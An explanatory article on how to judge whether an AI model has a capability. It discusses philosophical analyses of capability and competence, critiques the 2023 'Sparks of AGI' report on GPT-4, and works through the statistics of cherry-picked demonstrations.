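# Judging whether an AI model has a capability: impressive demonstrations and claims of general intelligence

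## What it means to say that a model has a capability

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is something the model can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, such as translating a contract or finding a bug in a program. Developers announce capabilities when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments have called for independent tests. The evidence is mostly demonstrations, which are examples of a model's output chosen to show what it can do, and scores on standard tests. The largest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, although definitions differ. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 model showed "sparks" of AGI, citing mainly selected examples. OpenAI's president made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra in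 September 2026, with test scores alongside the demonstrations.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) complained in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that people throughout the field talk about capabilities, yet hardly anyone had asked what the word means. Suppose, for example, that a model writes a proof of a theorem once, and mathematicians check it and find no gap. People will then say that the model "can prove theorems", and they may mean any of four things.

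| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One success: the model proved this theorem on this occasion | Nothing definite about the next attempt | An error in the proof, or human help that nobody mentioned |
| Best set-up: the model can prove this theorem with the most favourable instructions, tools and number of attempts | Someone who rebuilds the set-up, and allows as many attempts, will get a proof again | Repeated failure in the rebuilt set-up |
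| Reliability: the model proves this theorem and close variants of it on most attempts | The next attempt will probably succeed, and so will one with the symbols renamed | A low success rate over many attempts |
| General ability: the model can prove theorems | Success on theorems from other branches of mathematics, including ones unlike anything in its training data | Failures that cluster outside one familiar kind of problem |

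These are not strictly ordered, since a model can be broad without being reliable, or the reverse. It might prove one theorem in ten from every branch of mathematics, or every theorem in plane geometry and none outside it.

Which claim matters depends on the use. A mathematician who can check proofs quickly may be satisfied with one success in a thousand attempts. A hospital that uses a model to calculate drug doses needs it to be reliable, but has little need for it to do topology as well. The threshold is lowest for harmful outputs, where a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern, as Harding and Sharadin note.

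### Models, prompts, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training on text sets its numerical parameters. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

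Answers vary between attempts because of that draw. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens, and at most settings the same question can lead to different answers. Each draw affects the ones after it, so if one attempt at a proof draws "by induction" early on and another draws "by contradiction", the two will proceed differently, and one may reach the result while the other gets stuck. The software can instead always take the top-scoring token, which removes this source of variation, but the evaluator then sees only one of the many answers the model could have given.

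Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. For a long proof, the chance is tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the odds of producing one particular 300-token proof are one in a number with about 1,400 digits. A sceptic about a page of correct mathematics should therefore worry less about chance than about whether the proof was in the training data, a person helped, or someone ran the model thousands of times and showed only the one good result. Guessing is a serious worry with yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice tests.

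A prompt is the text given to a model, and different prompts can pose the same problem. For example, "What is 23 + 34?" and "Find the sum of 23 and 34" both pose the problem of adding 23 and 34. A model can fail at a problem when given one prompt and solve it when given another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the problems are fixed, different researchers can use the benchmark and compare results, but the problems may differ from the ones people care about. This raises the question of whether the test measures the ability in its name, which psychologists call construct validity. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a benchmark score cannot be part of the definition of a capability. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and many, such as making a new scientific discovery or writing a beautiful poem, may never have a good one. *Data and Evaluation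 Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), an engineering paper, similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share the same conditions.

The harness is the software around the model. It writes the prompts, handles the answers, calls tools such as a calculator or a web browser, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and repeats the cycle without a person stepping in. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language model that acts in the world as a model plus a harness. If the harness ran each draft of the theorem's proof through a proof checker and sent the errors back, then the model and the checker proved the theorem together. A harness can make a large difference to performance. The textbook describes models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi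 but played reasonably once the system around them added explicit steps of reasoning and verification.

Harding and Sharadin treat it as a matter of convention whether the harness counts as part of the model. They take the model to be the bare function, and count everything else, from the prompt to the method of drawing tokens, as background conditions of the test. When the surrounding software becomes very complex and chains many calls together, they are willing to call the whole system a new model. Either convention works, as long as it is clear whether a capability claim is about the bare function or the whole system.

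### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a version of this problem. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language on a particular occasion. People who know a language still lose track of long sentences when tired and make slips when distracted. Chomsky treated memory limits, distraction and random error as irrelevant to the grammar that the speaker knows.

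"Knowledge" is an awkward word to apply to software, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without it. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can be present without the other. A student can pass an exam without the ability by cheating, or have the ability and fail because of panic.

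A model can fail a task despite having the ability to do it, as some tests of grammar show. When a sentence nests clauses inside clauses, a verb may have to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence, which both people and machines find hard. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on such sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf point out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested without such preparation. Lampinen (2023) repeated the comparison with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

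The worked examples may have taught the models a little of the skill on the spot. But the human participants had practised too, so this objection applies equally to both groups and cannot justify the original result.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial. A fair comparison has to allow for the different things that hold each of them back. It follows, as Harding and Sharadin point out, that giving two models the same prompt is not automatically fair, since the prompt may happen to suit one and hamper the other.

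Cases where a model succeeds at a test without having the ability it is meant to measure are just as well documented. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019), whose work Harding and Sharadin describe, found that three crude rules about word order and overlap could explain most of its success. One rule was to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence shared enough words with the first. This rule is often right, but it fails on a pair such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the words are the same but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. When the researchers built test items on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

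A success or a failure is only weak evidence about ability until we know why it happened. A single failed item can come from an unlucky draw, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* classes it as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

### The conditional analysis

Machine-learning practitioners' working definition, as Harding and Sharadin reconstruct it, is that a model can do a task if it reliably does the task under some conditions. This definition excludes UNIFORM and allows a capable model to fail under a bad prompt, but it also counts a model as capable when its success is a coincidence.

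The paper's running example is Kevin, who sorts vases into genuine Ming pieces and forgeries and is right nearly every time. Kevin may still be unable to detect forgeries. He might have seen all these vases before, with their labels, or he might be sorting them by wear and tear in a set where the battered ones happen to be the fakes. Similarly, if a prompt instructs a language model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

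To exclude such cases, they add a condition and call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds, across the problems that make up the task, when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. One can read this as requiring a high conditional probability, P(success | attempt), for some set-up.

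Saying that a model is "trying" to do a task is a claim about what explains its output, and does not imply will or effort. Harding and Sharadin offer a test for this that looks only at behaviour. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer from 57 to 58, while writing "plus" instead of the plus sign should leave the answer unchanged. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first part of the test because it gives the same answer whatever the numbers are.

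An evaluator can test the theorem the same way, by removing an assumption it needs so that the statement becomes false. If the model was working out a proof, its old argument should fail at some step, but if it was reciting, it may repeat the argument word for word. Renaming the variables should not hurt its performance. As worded, the test requires the *same* output after an irrelevant change, but a proof can be written correctly in many ways, and random sampling will vary the wording anyway. An evaluator would therefore have to compare whether the proofs are valid, over several attempts, instead of comparing their texts.

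Harding and Sharadin's analysis discards outputs that were not attempts, so it can give a much higher success rate than a user would see. If a model is given 100 problems, refuses or goes off topic on 30, and solves 63 of the other 70, its success rate on the problems it attempted is 90%, but the user gets correct answers to only 63% of the full set. Both figures are accurate, but they support different claims, so anyone reporting one should specify which it is. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution about ability claims when the model attempts only a narrow range of the problems.

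Their "capability" mixes elements of the four claims about the theorem. It requires reliability across problems, not just one success, but only under some set of conditions, which may be ones that no ordinary user can reproduce. For practical purposes they add a narrower notion, ability in a particular deployment, under the conditions that will apply there. The two notions can differ in either direction. Kevin could lack the general ability and still work perfectly well for an auctioneer who only ever shows him vases he has memorised. Conversely, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful answer keeps its general ability to produce such answers, but the product that people use lacks it.

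### When a model succeeds only after further training

The hardest cases for this analysis come from fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from a finished model's parameters. A model might fail to produce a valid proof whatever the prompt, then prove theorems reliably after its developer fine-tunes it on a few hundred proofs. Did the original model already have the ability?

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so strictly it produces a different model, and only that later model has shown the ability. They qualify this in a footnote, saying that if the extra training took very little computation compared with the original training, the later model's success is indirect evidence that the earlier one already had the ability. The definition requires only that favourable conditions exist, and a search through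 prompts can miss them, so light fine-tuning may be a practical substitute for searching longer.

That seems right at the extremes. An hour of training on a handful of examples is unlikely to have created a mathematician's ability from nothing, while a training run as large as the original one might well have. The analysis provides no cutoff between these cases. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. This is sensible, and it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree.

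Defining capability by probability makes its degrees explicit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of what further training adds to a model's reasoning, sorts problems by the model's chance of solving them. Below a vanishingly small threshold, success is effectively impossible. Above a higher threshold, the model counts as capable, and its successes are more than "lucky guesses". Between the two, the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the chance of proving our theorem from one in a thousand to nine in ten. By this definition, the original model lacked the capability. But running it several thousand times and checking every result would probably have produced a proof, so the claim about the best set-up was true before the extra training. If the original chance was zero, that claim was also false, and the training added something new.

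Training can also hide an ability. Developers commonly fine-tune models on people's preferences between answers, partly to stop the models from producing text such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think the ability survives: this fine-tuning makes few changes to the parameters compared with earlier training, a little more fine-tuning undoes those changes, and the right prompt gets around them. In their terms, the model "tries" much less often but still succeeds when it does.

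If such training worked perfectly, no prompt would ever produce an attempt. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, even though "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. This is an old counterexample to conditional theories of human ability, in which someone would succeed by trying but is unable to try. Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) propose requiring that some action practically open to the agent would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest reading "practically open" as the probability that the model produces text which counts as that action. This improves the definition but makes it depend on how often the model makes an attempt as well as on how often the attempts succeed, so an evaluator has to estimate both.

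### Two opposite errors

A common mistake in judging models is anthropomorphism, which means reading human abilities into their outputs without enough evidence. A person who explains a legal argument fluently can usually apply it too, so a reader who sees a fluent explanation from a model expects the same of the model. This expectation can be badly wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues report work by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then failed to apply it, in ways that no human who could give the definition would.

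The opposite error is to deny that a model has an ability because it fails under conditions that would not trouble a person, or because it succeeds by unfamiliar means. Millière and Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias. They object that researchers are quick to say a model may score well without being competent, but slow to say it may be competent despite scoring badly. They suspect the motive is a respectable wish to restrain anthropomorphism, but think this remedy replaces one bias with another.

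The first form of the bias is to treat every failure as proof of inability. Hu and Frank (2024) tested in two ways whether models track grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Stating a judgment about grammar is a separate skill, and a model can lack it even when its probabilities follow the grammar closely. A low limit on the computation a model may use before answering can hide an ability in the same way.

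The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from the human one. They argue that competence depends on how general the method is. A network that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent at addition, even if the procedure is nothing like the one taught in school, whereas a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it can't answer a sum outside the table.

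A related mistake is to score nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how evaluators might do this in tests of grammar, by expecting a model to be perfect or nearly so before they grant it human-like competence and overlooking the mistakes that people make on the same sentences. An easy remedy is to give people the test under matching conditions and count their errors too.

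If any failure can be blamed on an interfering factor, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore excuse a failure only if the factor actually worsens performance and is independent of the ability being tested. Difficulty with the answer format may qualify, but difficulty with logic cannot excuse a failure to prove theorems. The most direct check, they say, is to look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network trained on clock arithmetic, and found that it had already formed a general method for the sums while memorised answers were still interfering. Its score on new problems improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

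Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information to produce its output. A prominent example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. Such work requires access to the model's parameters and is mostly confined to small models and narrow tasks. Such evidence is therefore rare for the models that make the news, and Van Duijn and colleagues found almost none for models running in a harness. People outside the company that made a commercial model can usually study only its behaviour, so they have to vary the problems, the prompts and the number of attempts to find out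 which of the four claims that behaviour supports.

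## What selected demonstrations show: the 2023 report on GPT-4

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report of about 155 pages in which they reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Like anyone else outside OpenAI, they could type prompts and read the output, but they did not know what text OpenAI had used for training. However, they had early access to an unrestricted version for six months, before OpenAI had fine-tuned it for public release, and were working on connecting it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). The description of the report here is second-hand and comes from press coverage, critics, and public remarks by its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck.

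### What the team did and claimed

The team gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, many of them odd, and judged the answers by reading them. A New York Times article that Deccan Herald republished describes several. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It also wrote a program to judge a person's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron running for US president. When the team asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on them.

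The end of that answer is less impressive. GPT-4 said to place the nail on the bottle cap with its flat end down and its point up, and explained that the sharp tip would keep the nail from rolling or sliding off (Fox Business, *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*). But the tip would point into the air and touch nothing, so if the nail stayed put, it would be because of the flat head. The plan is sensible but the reason given for its last step is wrong, so a reader who saw only the plan would think better of the answer than one who checked the explanation.

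In the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck described the example that convinced him. He had asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude, but it had the parts that a unicorn needs. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, since it would be a strange thing to make, and he concluded that GPT-4 had a grasp of the concept. The team also removed the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, which it did.

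The team drew a very broad conclusion from examples like these. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes the team's claim that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting. The team also wrote that GPT-4's performance was strikingly close to human level and that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that they called it only a first step towards more general systems. Most of the evidence for this claim of general ability consists of single successes.

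### Why the team distrusted benchmarks

Bubeck gave several reasons for setting standard tests aside. The first was contamination, which is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Google had published a large collection of tests called BIG-bench and hidden a code in it so that anyone could tell whether a model had been trained on the files. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that it had been trained on all of BIG-bench, but the evidence shows only that its training data included some text containing the code, which might have been one file or all of them. Setting BIG-bench aside was still reasonable, because a score on it would have been hard to interpret either way.

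He also found the existing tests too easy for GPT-4 and badly suited to open-ended work. For example, if a benchmark scores a film review by its resemblance to one that a person wrote, a model will lose marks for writing a better one.

GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon questions it scored higher than every human user of the practice site. Bubeck said a headline announcing that Amazon could hire GPT-4 would be misleading, because the interviews were made for people. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people normally do, but GPT-4 started every session with no memory of the last one. Passing the interview is therefore weaker evidence that a model can do the job than that a person can, which is a problem of construct validity.

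Bubeck's alternative was to ask creative questions whose answers nobody could look up, and then ask follow-up questions. The advantage over a fixed test is that the tester can respond to a suspicion as soon as it arises, as the team did when it removed the unicorn's horn. Bubeck still held this view two years later, after moving to OpenAI. In a debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he said that benchmarks do not show understanding, and that people can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. His opponent, the linguist Emily Bender, argued that a chatbot's output makes sense because the people reading it make sense of it.

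Her point applies especially to conversation. A tester who likes an answer may ask a question that invites another good one, and may read an ambiguous reply generously. Without a fixed list of questions or a score, a second tester can't repeat the exercise and compare results. A tester who improvises questions also knows no more about the training data than one who uses a benchmark. Nobody had written the Gandhi letter before, but there is plenty of text about Gandhi, electrons and election campaigns. The letter shows that GPT-4 could combine familiar material in a new way, which is worth knowing but is a narrower ability than general intelligence.

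### The limits that the team admitted

The report also covered GPT-4's weaknesses, including a section on planning. Bubeck explained the planning problem in the Microsoft Research podcast with a sum like 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. The task is to change one digit so that the total changes by a specified amount. To raise it by 27, for instance, a person might notice that changing 21 to 22 in the second product adds one more 27. GPT-4 couldn't try out the options before answering, so it picked a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it generated a justification for it.

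Some of GPT-4's weakness at arithmetic came from how the team prompted it. It often got sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when it had to answer immediately. When the team told it to write down every intermediate step first, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. These results are among the more informative in the report because they give a rate over many problems and specify the conditions.

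GPT-4 also made up facts. It placed the McDonald's at Seattle's airport at gate C2, when the right answer was B3, and Bubeck warned against using it for critical work. It had discovered no new mathematics. It could not retain what it learned from one session to the next, and Bubeck called memory and learning the two fundamental things it lacked. Unfamiliar tools were arguably another weakness. In one example in the report, the team described functions that worked in reverse, and GPT-4 called them as if they were the ordinary kind. This is a counterexample to Bubeck's claim in the podcast that a user could make up a new set of software functions, describe them, and have GPT-4 use them correctly.

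WinBuzzer (2023) quotes another Microsoft researcher, Ece Kamar, as saying that GPT-4's impressive behaviours "are not always consistent". So GPT-4 did not succeed every time on at least some of the examples, and readers need to know how often it failed.

### An undisclosed model

Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a press release "masquerading as science" in an essay that Communications of the ACM reprinted. His main complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so scientists could not find out whether a good answer was new or copied. He also passed on the computer scientist Ernest Davis's worry that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to the training data. If a critic types in a problem that GPT-4 gets wrong, a later version may have trained on it, so solving that problem would be weak evidence that the later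 version can solve others like it.

The secrecy of GPT-4's training data matters less for some claims than for others. Anyone can check a proof line by line, or run a program, without knowing what produced it, so a correct proof is enough if the claim is only that GPT-4 produced one on one occasion. The training data become essential when the claim is that GPT-4 reasoned its way to the proof and would do the same with other theorems. Bubeck's belief that there was no TikZ unicorn online was plausible, but only OpenAI could have searched the training data for one. The horn test helps even without that search, because a model that had merely memorised a finished drawing would have no obvious way to put a missing horn back on a drawing of its own.

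Outsiders also could not use the version of GPT-4 that the team had tested. OpenAI fine-tuned the model before release to prevent hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, and Microsoft told the New York Times that the public version was less powerful. This is plausible, since such training can hide an ability, and the team was open about having used an early version. But if the public GPT-4 failed at one of the published tasks, a defender could always excuse the failure by saying that the earlier version would have succeeded. The companies could have addressed this problem by letting a few independent researchers put their own questions to the early version.

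### A loose definition and an interested author

Marcus also thought the claim was too vague to be proved wrong. He asked why a pocket calculator or Siri wouldn't count as an early and incomplete AGI if GPT-4 did. WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) notes that AGI has no concrete definition, and that the team relied on exam results and the wide variety of things GPT-4 could do.

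The team took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race and intelligence. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who mocked the report in *Episode 11* (2023) of their podcast, urged listeners to check its citations and linked to a 1997 editorial that the team had cited for the definition. The statement's origin is embarrassing, and fewer than half of the 131 researchers invited to sign it did, but its content is a bigger problem for judging GPT-4. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience, but it doesn't specify how much of each is enough. By the team's own account, GPT-4 was poor at planning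 and couldn't carry what it learned from one session to the next, so it fell short on two of these abilities.

Bubeck's best reply to critics was that they expect too much. People are not universal problem-solvers, he said, and can take months to adapt to a change in their surroundings, so it makes no sense to demand universality from a machine. That is a good answer to anyone who would call a system intelligent only if it could do everything, but it doesn't specify what a system must do to qualify. He was more specific when he said he would consider GPT-4 full AGI if it also had memory and could learn new concepts, which critics can at least test for.

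In Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave a fair verdict that the report showed "some interesting phenomena" and then made "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer later co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that talk of AGI creates an illusion that researchers agree about their goal and makes bad science worse, and calls for more specific goals. For the unicorn drawing, a specific claim might be that GPT-4 draws a recognisable version of a named object in TikZ on most attempts, which anyone with access to the model could disprove if it were false.

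The remaining complaint was that the team worked for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and was putting GPT-4 into its own products. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that large companies were turning the research paper into a format for "PR pitches". He noted that the team had described its own approach as subjective and informal in the paper's introduction. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they had chosen the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

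In the team's defence, it had access to the model only because of its employer, and it published failures that an advertisement would have left out. A commercial interest cannot make a valid proof invalid, but it can influence which examples are included, how often someone retries a prompt before giving up, and what the title is. A sensible reader will therefore trust the parts that anyone can check and discount those that depend on the team's choices.

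### A riddle and a proof

Two of the report's examples attracted detailed criticism, and both are short enough to check. The first is an old riddle that the team offered as evidence of common sense. A man has to take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. He can't leave the fox alone with the chicken, or the chicken alone with the corn. He has to take the chicken first, and GPT-4 solved the riddle correctly.

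A critic on social media replaced the fox in the river-crossing puzzle with a cow, and GPT-4 mistakenly left the cow alone with the corn. The cow and the chicken are safe together, but both eat corn, so the man has to take the corn across first. He then fetches the cow, brings the corn back, takes the chicken over, and returns for the corn. The solution to the original puzzle fails here because it takes the chicken first, leaving the cow with the corn. GPT-4's error is the one we would expect if it was repeating that familiar answer.

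The critic also asked GPT-4 how it had solved the original, and it replied that it already knew the puzzle. The reply adds little evidence, because the riddle is famous and a model would probably call it familiar however it had arrived at the answer. The failure with the cow raises a serious doubt about this example, but it is a single result picked by someone who wanted to make a point, and a person who knew the riddle well might also start with the chicken out of habit. Settling the doubt requires testing GPT-4 on many altered problems and counting the errors, which later researchers set out to do.

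The rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes has a milder form of the same weakness. It uses Euclid's argument, which is in many textbooks, so GPT-4 did not have to discover it and added only the verse.

The other disputed example is an algebra proof about a function g. At one point, GPT-4 has a number x for which g(x) > x², and a number y chosen so that g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. It then states that g(y) must be less than y², since otherwise the sum would be greater than 2xy, and gives no further reason. The team called the proof correct, but one reader called this step "complete nonsense" and the proof wrong.

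The step is valid. Suppose that g(y) were at least y². Then g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y². A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, and expanding this gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy. The sum would therefore be greater than 2xy, which contradicts the choice of y. After other readers supplied this argument, the critic changed "incorrect" to "incomplete". The proof was also untidy, because GPT-4 mixed up its variable names and, near the end, referred to the uniqueness of "y given y".

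So the team was roughly right about the step, and the first objection to it was mistaken. But the reader had to supply the inequality that makes the step work, and we can't tell from the text alone whether GPT-4 could have done so. An evaluator could ask GPT-4 about the step in several fresh sessions and count how often it came up with the inequality.

Critics also choose their examples. WIRED printed a list of ten six-letter words that a chatbot had produced when asked for words with "k" as the third letter. Only four fit, and one of those, "Bekind", isn't a word. The failure is real, but it is a poor guide to the model's other abilities, because a language model receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them.

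### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If someone tries 20 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is an 88% chance of at least one success to show the public. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly produce one too, so a single selected success does little to distinguish the two models.

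| Actual success rate | Chance of success on one trial fixed in advance | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Chance of at least one success in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change our minds. It is the result's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a success picked from 20 tries, the ratio between the 90% model and the 10% model is 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.1. For a success on a single trial that the tester fixed in advance, it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If we first thought the two models equally likely, the picked success would raise our confidence in the better one from 50% to about 53%, and the success on the single fixed trial would raise it to 90%.

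A single attempt chosen in advance is much stronger evidence of a capability than the best of 20. Researchers can select their best results without meaning to, for example by rewording a prompt until it works and publishing the final wording, or by trying 20 puzzles and writing up the most striking answer.

Reporting the failures solves most of the problem. If the tester reports 18 successes in 20 attempts, that is overwhelming evidence that the model succeeds 90% of the time rather than 10%, and two successes would be equally strong evidence for the 10% rate. The number of attempts is easy to publish, and without it a reader can hardly tell a dependable ability from a rare one.

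Defenders of the report can fairly answer that it contained many examples from very different fields, but this helps their case only if the tasks were fixed in advance. If the team had listed 30 tasks beforehand, allowed itself 20 tries at each, and got at least one success on all 30, the result would be strong evidence. A model with a 10% success rate on each try would manage that only about 2% of the time, so the result would favour a model with a 90% success rate by roughly 49 to 1. If the team was free to replace tasks that didn't work, that advantage largely disappears, because a weak model would also eventually produce enough successes to fill the report. Bubeck describes people following their curiosity from one question to the next, which is a fine way to explore a new system but very different from working through a fixed list.

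### What a demonstration does establish

A selected success is excellent evidence against a prediction that a model will never do something, because it shows that the output is possible. GPT-4's unicorn refutes the claim that a model trained to predict text could never draw a recognisable animal in code, however many attempts the drawing took, as long as nobody helped and the model wasn't copying. Bubeck said that GPT-4 had done many, if not most, of the things he had expected it to be unable to do.

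A demonstration also suggests what to test next. After seeing the unicorn, a researcher can test whether GPT-4 can draw a lobster or a bicycle, whether it can move the horn to the tail, and how often each attempt works. The researcher can list these tests, decide what counts as a success, and run them all. The team did some of this follow-up testing when it removed the horn. The original drawing is of little use in counting successes, because its success prompted the count.

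The report often compares GPT-4's answer with a worse one from ChatGPT, which at the time ran on an older model. If the researchers had searched for prompts on which GPT-4 did well, the older model was at a disadvantage. Testing both models on new prompts, with the same number of attempts for each, would have removed this disadvantage.

All of this assumes that the demonstration shows what happened. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a man's hands and talk with him as he drew pictures and played games. Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. It later acknowledged that the model had responded to still images and typed prompts, and that the spoken conversation was added afterwards. The prompts also gave the model more help than the video implied. For rock, paper, scissors, Google had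 shown the model pictures of the hand gestures and hinted that they were a game.

The Gemini video showed a conversation that never took place, which is a different fault from selection. GPT-4 did produce the TikZ unicorn in response to the request that Bubeck described, however many attempts it took. The Gemini video could not show even that such a conversation was possible. With Google's explanation of how it was made, the video did show that Gemini could recognise the game from a few still pictures and a hint.

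### Did later models prove the report right?

Some of the team's judgments still look right. GPT-4 was a step towards more general systems, as the team said, at least in that its successors do more things and do them better. In 2023 Bubeck named proving a new theorem as a clear threshold that GPT-4 had not reached. In December 2024 he took part in a debate (Simons Institute, *Debate*, 2024) on whether scaling up language models in the current way was enough to produce the new proof techniques that the great open problems of mathematics require. Three months later, in the Computer History Museum debate, he said that models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. He worked for OpenAI by then, and claims of that kind need to be checked one proof at a time.

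The team was less certain how the improvement would come, and said it might require a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction. Later models still produce their answers one token at a time, but developers have trained many of them to write out long chains of intermediate steps first. The team had done something close to this by hand with its multiplication problems, so its small experiment was a better guide on this point than its speculation about a new paradigm.

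Whether any system counts as AGI is still in dispute. A later commentary in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that generally intelligent systems now exist by reasonable standards. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus argues that the recurring faults of language models are inherent in the technology. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about the standard for AGI, and the 2023 report did not set a standard that could decide between them.

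Even if the optimists are right about today's models, that would support the team's forecast much more than its claim about GPT-4, a different model with the limits described above. Nor would it show that the method was sound. A doctor who diagnoses an illness from a patient's handwriting may be right, but we'd still want to know how often the method is wrong before trusting it. For demonstrations, that means looking at every system that has greatly impressed its testers, including those that later proved disappointing. The year before the report appeared, Google dismissed an engineer who had become convinced, largely through long conversations with a chatbot, that it was sentient. He too had asked a language model open-ended questions and found the answers astonishing, but few experts accepted his conclusion. A method that can lead intelligent people to both beliefs is not enough by itself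 to establish a new claim, whether about GPT-4 in 2023 or GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

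## Tests that change the problem but keep the task

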